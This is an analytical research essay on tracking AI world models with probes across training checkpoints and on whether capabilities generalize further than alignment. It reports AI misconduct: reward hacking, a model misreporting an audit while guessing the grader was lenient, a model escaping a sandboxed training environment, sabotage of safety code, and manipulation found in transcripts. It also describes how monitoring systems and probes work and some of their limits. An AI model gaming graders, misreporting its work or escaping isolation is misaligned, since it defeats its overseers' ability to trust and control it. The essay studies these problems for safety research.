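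Probes in production can need even less compute, because they can use activations the model already computes. OpenAI's monitoring system applies probes first and reserves most of its computation for later stages, according to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report from Diario TI. A tracking test needs extra runs of each checkpoint, but these take little compute. The size of the test depends more on how many reliable labels the developer can produce than on compute.

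### Probes that stay comparable

A probe may fail at a later checkpoint because the network now represents the same fact along a different direction. If the developer trains a new probe each time, part of any trend may come from the probes. If it keeps the old probe, a falling score may mean only that the direction has moved. Let A(s, t) be the score at checkpoint t of a probe trained at checkpoint s. The two possible trends are then:

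refitted: A(t, t)

frozen: A(s, t), with s fixed

Liu and colleagues measured both for two kinds of probe. One is a small transformer that receives the network's activations layer by layer. The other, called a LoRA probe, works by learning small adjustments to the network's own weights. The scores are AUC-ROC, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Probe | Trained and tested at step 200,000 | Trained at 200,000, tested at 1,400,000 | Trained and tested at 1,400,000 |
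|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| LoRA probe | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The refitted score shows that the model's success had not become harder to predict, although a developer with only the frozen LoRA probe would conclude that it had.

The small transformer's probe worked almost as well on later checkpoints, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the relationship between activations and correct answers does not depend on the particular weights. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects easy questions, which tend to stay easy throughout training. One of their tests fits this explanation. When they added random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint, its average score fell from 50% to 29%. The probe predicted a fall from 52% to only 46%, but it still ranked questions about as well as before, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. To test this explanation, a developer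 could train a second probe on the text of the questions alone and check how much the activations add.

Linear probes did much worse in this study, with an average AUC-ROC of 0.58, about the same as a prediction from the model's loss. A more powerful probe may be necessary, but it is also more likely to learn the task itself.

Frozen probes are easier to justify when checkpoints are closely related. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained probes on a base model to measure which statements it treats as true, then tested them on held-out datasets before applying them unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the model. Testing on held-out data helps ensure that a probe detects something general, but not that the model represents a fact in the same place throughout pretraining.

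The best available approach is to report the scores of both the frozen probe and the refitted probe across checkpoints. If the refitted score holds while the frozen one falls, the direction that encodes the information has probably moved. If both fall, the network may have lost the information. Every refit should use the same amount of data and the same settings. *Shifting Mechanisms* also redrew its data and retrained each probe eight times, then reported how much the results varied. A change between checkpoints that is smaller than this variation is not evidence of a trend.

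Choosing which layer to probe can introduce hindsight. Rubin and colleagues used the same layers and other settings at all seven pretraining checkpoints, so changes in the settings could not create a trend. But they had chosen some of those settings using the finished model, which does not exist during a live run. A developer would have to choose them using an earlier model, or a small one trained with the same recipe.

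### Comparing scores over time

Researchers also need to use the same questions at every checkpoint to measure a trend. Suppose a researcher uses a probe to look for answers that the model knows but does not yet give, and so tests the probe only on questions the model still gets wrong. At first, the test has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The probe finds the answers to 60% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, so it scores 40% overall. Once the model learns to answer the easy questions, the researcher drops them from the test. The probe's overall score falls to 20%, although its score on the hard questions has not changed.

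Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, ran into this problem with a 30-million-weight transformer that learned to answer questions by following a chain of relations between invented entities. Probes could predict the answer slightly better than chance before the network gave it. With 40 possible answers, the probe was right 5.6% of the time on questions in English-like sentences, compared with 2.5% for random guessing and 4.8% for a baseline that used only how common each answer was.

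Lam-Muir planned to track this score over training but first checked whether enough questions stayed in the test. A usable set needed at least two unanswered questions for each of the 40 answers at every checkpoint in some period. No period met this requirement, even one with only two neighboring checkpoints, and no question remained eligible throughout the stage. About 45% of the eligible questions dropped out from one checkpoint to the next. Only 8.9% did so because the network had learned them, but that is enough to bias the trend.

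Lam-Muir considered smoothing the curve, shortening the period, moving the probe, relaxing the requirement and defining the starting point afterward. Each change would have produced a number that didn't measure what the study set out to measure. Lam-Muir therefore reported that the experiment, as designed, could not answer the question. The hidden information may still have grown.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by fixing the questions before the run and scoring all of them at every checkpoint, including those the model has learned to answer. It can then count how many questions only the probe gets right, only the model gets right, both get right, and neither gets right. The first count may still fall as the model learns, but the developer can use the other three to see why.

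When a study tests many probes, some will score well by chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained one probe for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, 480 in all, and picked the best for each dataset. To check whether chance could explain the results, the study compared its probes with random directions and with simple rules based on features such as prompt length. A tracking study that repeats this at 20 checkpoints has 9,600 scores to choose from. It should select its probes on one dataset and test them on another, and it should set the rule for declaring a change before the training run begins.

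Even a rule fixed in advance can fail on a long series of measurements. Lam-Muir's automatic classifier for the shape of learning curves labeled one curve a gradual climb, although accuracy was zero at 71% of 1,643 measurements and never exceeded 3 out of 40. The classifier relied partly on the highest value, and a long enough series of random results will contain a high value by chance. Developers should test such a rule on simulated noise of the same length as the real series.

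### Reinforcement learning and long transcripts

After pretraining, a model may learn by working as an agent, and its transcripts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Storing one layer's activations for 100 transcripts of a million tokens each would take 1.6 TB per checkpoint. Most of those tokens don't change the state of the project, so the developer could record activations only once after each action. With 2,000 actions per transcript, that would take 3.2 GB.

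A more serious difficulty is that each checkpoint's transcripts contain different states, because a better agent reaches different files and makes different mistakes. The developer could keep the states the same by running every checkpoint over a fixed set of transcripts. But these become less typical of the model as it improves, so the developer also needs fresh transcripts from each checkpoint. If probe results on the two sets show different trends, the developer should check whether the mix of states has changed before concluding anything about the world model.

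Reinforcement learning can also raise a benchmark score by teaching a model to exploit flaws in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, and probes that detect it. This is some evidence that internal measurements can help interpret scores distorted by cheating. Developers should keep any such probe out of the reward, because training a model against a probe can change what the probe detects without improving the behavior or the world model behind it.

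### What developers measure and decide

Anthropic and OpenAI already measure models' internals during training, mostly to catch misconduct, but the trends they use to judge abilities come from tests of behavior. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company evaluates several snapshots from training. It then uses the release candidate's abilities and the trend leading up to it to judge whether the model crosses the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk. The evidence consists of automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, and assessments by outside experts.

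Anthropic used internal measurements of Opus 5 to judge how far it could trust its tests of the model's behavior. It applied natural language autoencoders, which decode a model's activations into text, to transcripts that its monitors had flagged. In one expense-auditing task, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would note an overlap between two charges. The text decoded from its activations included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader, and the final report double-counted the charge without a note. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot, so the findings are weaker evidence about the released model.

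Anthropic searched reinforcement-learning transcripts from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for unusually strong activity in chosen internal features, such as one associated with guilt. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the search flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile and found cases of manipulation and security bypass. This method is useful for choosing transcripts to review, but it measures trends poorly. If the developer recomputes the percentile at each checkpoint, the search will always flag about 1% of the data, however common the behavior becomes.

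Anthropic has also compared checkpoints to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. For Claude Opus 4.6, it checked transcripts from two partly trained snapshots as well as the finished model. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it also reviewed by hand the cases where scores had fallen sharply between checkpoints. It found no explicit sandbagging. This check used behavior rather than activations, but a tracked probe might help answer the same question. If a model's test score fell while its probe score held steady, the developer would have reason to suspect that the model still had the ability.

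OpenAI reports the most direct effect on training. *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misaligned behavior across reinforcement-learning steps and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify training. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's system for catching individual incidents, which begins with activation probes. A reviewer model and then an investigating agent examine suspicious cases. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system covers all frontier reinforcement-learning runs.

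In September 2026, the system flagged within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. The published accounts credit the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

No developer discussed here has reported using a world-model probe to forecast an ability, although both companies have reasons to want better internal measurements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As more reasoning happens in activations, developers will learn less from what a model writes out.

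Diario TI reports that OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as many cases as possible, accepting false alarms, and sends a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag to the next stage. Similarly, when a world-model probe changes, a developer could run a full test of the ability it forecasts instead of halting training immediately. The developer could also run the full test at randomly chosen checkpoints where the probe had not changed. Over several runs, it would learn how often the probe gave false alarms and how often it missed an ability.

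### Access for outsiders

Outside researchers rarely have the series of checkpoints that this work requires. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute one checkpoint to test for misaligned behavior, but a single checkpoint cannot show a trend. Researchers can study the public checkpoints of open model families such as Pythia, OLMo and Apertus, but these models are much less capable than frontier ones.

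Outsiders could instead write the test sets and probe code, and the developer could run them on its own checkpoints. To make it harder to choose favorable checkpoints, the developer would publish a hash of each checkpoint file on a schedule agreed before training, and the outsiders would send the test questions only afterward. An auditor who later gained access to the files could check them against the hashes and repeat the measurements.

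## Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

World-model measurements assess a system's abilities. Some AI safety researchers worry more about what a system will try to do, and they expect abilities to carry over to unfamiliar situations better than good behavior does. If they are right, evidence that a system's abilities will generalize is also a reason to worry about its alignment.

### The asymmetry argument

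In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment because training corrects beliefs and goals differently. When a network has a false belief, it makes wrong predictions, and training adjusts its weights until the predictions improve. Questions about what the world is like have roughly one right answer, so very different kinds of training push networks toward it. But many different goals are self-consistent, and training doesn't correct a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every situation they test and departs from them elsewhere.

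Suppose one warehouse robot's goal is to get boxes to the right shelf, and another's is to make the manager's screen show that they got there. As long as the screen is accurate, both behave identically and earn the same reward. A better model of the warehouse helps both robots. The second also benefits from a better model of the screen, and may eventually find that changing the display is easier than moving the boxes.

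Nate Soares, also of MIRI, calls the moment when such differences start to matter the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he describes an AI system that becomes capable in domains far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, while its alignment fails to keep up. He compares good general reasoning to a well that many kinds of training push a system into, but falling into the well does not determine what the system uses its reasoning for.

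Soares expects a trained habit of not dismissing unpleasant possibilities to survive the sharp left turn, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. He expects training a system to accept being shut down to fail, because a system that has been switched off can achieve very little. Yudkowsky compares training a system to accept shutdown to teaching it arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555.

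Both support the argument with human evolution. Natural selection favored traits that helped people pass on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to maximize their descendants. People became capable enough to understand evolution, but they did not adopt that goal, and they use condoms to have sex without reproducing.

One commenter on Soares's post questions the link between accurate thinking and the determined pursuit of goals. The commenter argues that even if both rest on the same underlying structure, a system might become superhuman at science long before it resists shutdown. The commenter's analogy is that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, yet the industrial revolution gave people enormous amounts of energy without letting them turn it into matter.

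A newer version of the argument depends less on evolution. According to *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire, general ability improves performance on so many tasks that even badly designed training data can produce it. A model trained on Spanish Wikipedia by mistake instead of weather records would still learn something useful. Training for good values has to be much more precise. A system with the intended values might even score worse than one that flatters its raters, because it would sometimes tell them things they didn't want to hear. Training would then favor the wrong values before the system met any unfamiliar situation.

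The essay also argues that capable systems repair their own abilities but not their own goals. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. When it uses the rule to design a bridge, its calculations contradict each other, and it can trace the mistake. Now suppose it has learned to be nice and also to make people dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but it will decide whether to keep it based on its current desires, and there is no comparable failure to prompt a correction. The model could also have learned a desire to hold the values its developers intended, but *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that developers would first have to instill that desire cleanly enough for it to outweigh the others.

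### Three separate claims

People who find the sharp left turn plausible do not all believe the same thing. The threat combines three claims:

1. Capabilities will generalize to many domains that developers did not train for.
2. Alignment methods that worked before will stop working during this transition.
3. People will be unable to prevent the transition or restore alignment in time.

The first claim has two stronger versions. One adds that all the abilities will generalize together, and the other that they will generalize suddenly. Neither addition is essential to the concern, since the result could be just as bad if alignment methods failed slowly over several years and nobody found replacements.

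A capability overhang could cause a sudden transition if many skills cannot be used until a missing one is acquired. The missing skill might be part of the world model, such as knowledge that the system is a neural network and of how its developers train and test it. With that knowledge, a system could apply its existing planning skills to its own situation without further training. Developers would have no opportunity to respond with alignment methods that adjust weights.

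### The case that alignment generalizes further

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities took off for a reason that does not apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, and almost everything it learned disappears when it dies. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, that gives:

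2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion updates

Evolution makes one update per generation. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genes could improve. The takeoff in human capabilities came from this ability to pass on knowledge and did not require brains to improve suddenly.

AI developers don't have a comparable bottleneck to remove, because they already put most of their computation into training one large network. To repeat what happened in human evolution, they would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more optimization than the outer one, leave human values out of its objective, and never intervene. Pope accepts that progress could still be rapid if AI systems speed up AI research or gather their own training data on subjects such as biology. But he expects both to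 be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and he thinks researchers can study both in existing systems.

Pope also denies that human desires are an example of goals failing to generalize. He argues that such a failure requires a system to finish training in one environment and then behave differently in another. People keep learning throughout their lives, so an ancient human and a modern one are more like two separate training runs on different data.

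He then considers whether progress in capabilities has broken alignment methods so far. He lists eight alignment methods, including training on human feedback, and eleven advances in capabilities, including better ways to balance a model's size against its training data. He expects none of the 88 combinations to fail catastrophically, but he did not test them. He suggests that researchers pick pairs at random and measure the interference. His one exception is alignment methods that depend on a network's internal structure, which researchers may have to redesign for each new architecture. These include the probes a developer would need to monitor a network's goals from the inside.

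This reply is strong against the evolutionary analogy but weaker against the rest of the case. The advances on Pope's list are ordinary engineering improvements, whereas Soares worries about larger changes. The reply also doesn't refute the logarithm argument, because that argument depends on which errors the world exposes, not on how quickly human culture developed.

Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), mainly because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. It is easier to check that 37 × 73 = 2,701 than to find the factors of 2,701. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can reliably get it. Developers already use this difference when they train a language model on human feedback. They usually build a reward model, which scores the main model's outputs. Building one often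 takes only a small addition to a network that already understands text.

Millidge adds that a cautious system can handle uncertainty about values by assuming that unfamiliar outcomes are bad. Uncertainty about how to act is harder to handle, because a system that always avoids the unfamiliar will achieve little. He also argues that systems learn human values with almost no extra training, since people discuss them constantly and a network trained to predict text has to model what they write.

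Taken further, this argument implies that goals benefit directly from a better world model. A goal such as "keep the patients healthy" relies on the world model's concepts of patients and health, so as the model of health improves, the system better understands what the goal requires. A researcher commenting on Soares's post makes a related point about systems that learn a world model and a reward function separately and then plan with both. Such a system can test a plan against its goals in any situation it can simulate, whereas natural selection shaped human behavior directly. The researcher expects this ability to help alignment generalize, but not nearly enough to solve the problem.

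The weak point is the step from understanding a value to acting on it. With a better world model, developers can state a goal more accurately, but they still have to find the right concept inside the network and make the system pursue it. If the system later reorganizes its concepts, they may have to find that concept again. Millidge acknowledges that he does not fully understand how to instill values in the parts of a system that act from habit, without planning. He also warns that a powerful system could find outputs that a weaker reward model wrongly scores as good. A model can also judge well without acting on its judgment. Qwen3-0.6B's activations separated valid arguments from invalid ones while it answered "yes" to all of them.

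### Learning without supervision

Asking how much a system learns on its own can partly reconcile the two sides. Someone who doesn't know how to build a missile can still say she doesn't want one to hit her town. Her preferences cover technology she couldn't build, and a system that had learned them could apply them to technology nobody has built yet. This supports Pope and Millidge, and it applies to systems that people train on existing human knowledge and then supervise.

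Scientists, by contrast, come up with ideas, keep the ones that seem right, and build on them for generations. A system that did this without supervision would keep creating situations that its training did not cover. Each discovery would give it new options, and some would change the concepts used to define its goals. The taxi networks failed when researchers forced a detour on them, and this system would cause similar changes to its circumstances itself. Good behavior in today's models would be weak evidence of how such a system would behave, because those models acquired most of their knowledge from data that people wrote or selected.

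An optimist can reply that if each generation of systems is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can correct problems as they appear. That reply depends on the transition being gradual and on developers noticing the problems. One weakness of the argument from unsupervised learning is that no evidence from supervised systems could count against it. Researchers could test it more easily if they measured how much a system's knowledge changes during long periods of independent work. A language model's weights usually stay fixed during such work, so for now researchers would have to look mainly at the notes it saves and the text it is processing.

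### What a world-model measurement could test

The premises need different measurements, and only some of them concern the world model:

| Premise | Possible test | What the test would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Better modeling spreads across domains | Score world models of several unrelated domains at each checkpoint | Whether competence follows |
| Feedback corrects false beliefs | Plant a false fact, then probe for it as the system works | Whether the same happens where feedback is slow or vague |
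| Nothing similar corrects goals | Plant an unwanted preference and track it in the same way | Whether planted preferences behave like ones that arise in training |
| Systems learn what people value | Probe for a user's wishes, then swap them between runs | Whether the system acts on them in very unfamiliar situations |
| Alignment methods fail in the transition | Test the methods before and after each gain in ability | Whether they survive larger gains |

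World-model research is best placed to test the first premise. If a single core of good reasoning drives generalization, scores in unrelated domains should tend to improve together, beyond what extra data about each domain explains. If language models contain only local world models, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect, the scores should improve separately, which would be evidence against the strong version of the claim, in which all abilities generalize at once.

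The most direct test of the asymmetry would be to plant a false fact and an unwanted preference in the same model. Researchers could fine-tune a model to believe the false rule about logarithms and to encourage dependence in users, then let it work for a long time with feedback only from its tasks. Soares's view implies that the false rule should fade and the preference should not. If both faded at similar rates, his argument would be much weaker. None of the researchers cited here has run this experiment.

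A good world model is compatible with any goal. The theorems on broad competence concern agents that pursue whatever goals an observer gives them, so they don't show which goals a system would pursue on its own. Karvonen's chess network, for example, could use the same knowledge of chess to play like a stronger or a weaker player, so a perfect score for its model of the board would not have shown which one it was imitating.

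Knowledge of human values is also part of a world model, so a probe that finds it is not measuring alignment. Soares likewise says that correct answers to moral questions are little evidence either way about alignment. Causal tests come closer to measuring it. A researcher could copy the representation of one user's wishes into a run for another user and check whether the system's actions change to match. If they do, that would show that the system uses its model of people's wishes when it chooses actions, at least in the situations tested, but it could still be using that model to please a rater.

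### Experiments on goals that failed to generalize

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In the best-known demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin always sat at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

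The training levels fit two goals equally well, so the result shows that a network may learn the wrong one, not that good behavior is fragile in general. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a few percent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. Varied data also helped the taxi networks, but here it helped only because the researchers knew which two goals to separate.

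Later experiments on language models found that bad behavior can generalize surprisingly far. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned (for example, it said that AI should enslave humans), while the original model gave no misaligned answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the share was about 6%.

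The broad misbehavior did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code. This counts against the simple claim that abilities spread while trained behavior stays local. The same mechanism might spread good behavior, but the experiment shows that a small amount of narrow training can undo some of the good behavior developers had instilled.

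*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming environments where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other situations. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but the wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. How far a behavior generalizes may therefore depend on what it implies about the model.

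### Systems that exceeded their limits in 2026

The September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model reached the internet during training looks more like what Soares fears, because the model was capable enough to find a way past a restriction but not aligned enough to respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's June evaluation looks like a smaller example of the same problem.

These cases show that capable systems don't always respect the limits their developers intend, but they don't show that good behavior failed to generalize. If reinforcement learning had rewarded similar shortcuts, the systems were doing what they had learned to do, and the fault lay in the reward. That explanation fits the argument that training can select the wrong values from the start, which is a different alignment problem from the sharp left turn. The published accounts also don't include the number of runs in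 which a model had the same opportunity and didn't take it, so they can't show whether more capable models break limits more often.

The OpenAI incident is also some evidence against the third claim, that people won't be able to intervene, because the company caught the model quickly and paused training. Soares could reply that the turn has not happened yet, and that a more capable system might not have triggered the alarm.

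### Measuring competence and goals together

A test of whether capabilities generalize further than alignment has to measure both in the same situations. Let d be the distance of a situation from training, such as how far the researchers have moved the coin. Two quantities then matter:

C(d) = share of attempts that are competent, whatever goal they serve

A(d) = share of competent attempts that serve the intended goal

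The claim predicts that A falls faster than C as d grows. In CoinRun, an agent that falls into a pit is incompetent, and one that runs smoothly past the coin is competent with the wrong goal. The table uses invented numbers:

| Situations | C | A | Competent, intended goal | Competent, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like training | 95% | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| Somewhat different | 90% | 80% | 72% | 18% |
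| Very different | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Most of the drop in success from 94% to 40% comes from a change of goal, but an ordinary test would measure only the drop, which looks like lost ability.

Internal measurements could show why a model fails. The taxi network would be an easy place to start because its state includes both the current intersection and the destination. When a route goes wrong, a researcher could check whether the network had lost track of the taxi's position or its destination. Beckmann and colleagues showed that it loses track of the position on long rides. However, the destination comes from the input, so this check would test whether a network keeps to a goal it was given, not which goals it acquired in training.

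Researchers have begun to directly measure character traits in language models. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, describes persona vectors, which researchers find by comparing a model's activations on examples with and without a trait such as sycophancy. They can then monitor the trait and strengthen or weaken it, though the method doesn't reveal everything the model represents about it. Unwanted traits can also pass from one model to another through training data that looks clean, and some stay hidden until something triggers them, so a low reading doesn't prove that a trait is absent.

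Getting the labels is a bigger problem than training the probes. To train a probe that distinguishes "get the coin" from "reach the end", a researcher needs levels where the two goals differ. A program can generate any number of labeled examples of a game's state, but to label goals, someone first has to think of the wrong goal the system might have learned, and the dangerous goals may be ones nobody thought of.

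Developers already know one likely wrong goal, satisfying the grader instead of the user. They could write tasks in which the grader and the user conflict, train a probe to tell which one a model's actions serve, and run it at each checkpoint alongside the world-model probes. They would need a separate probe for the model's representation of the grader, since a model can represent in detail how it is scored and still do what the user asked. In Anthropic's expense-auditing case, researchers could repeat the task with and without a conflict between grader and user, and edit the representation of the grader in each version, to see whether the model's guess about a lenient grader affected its report.
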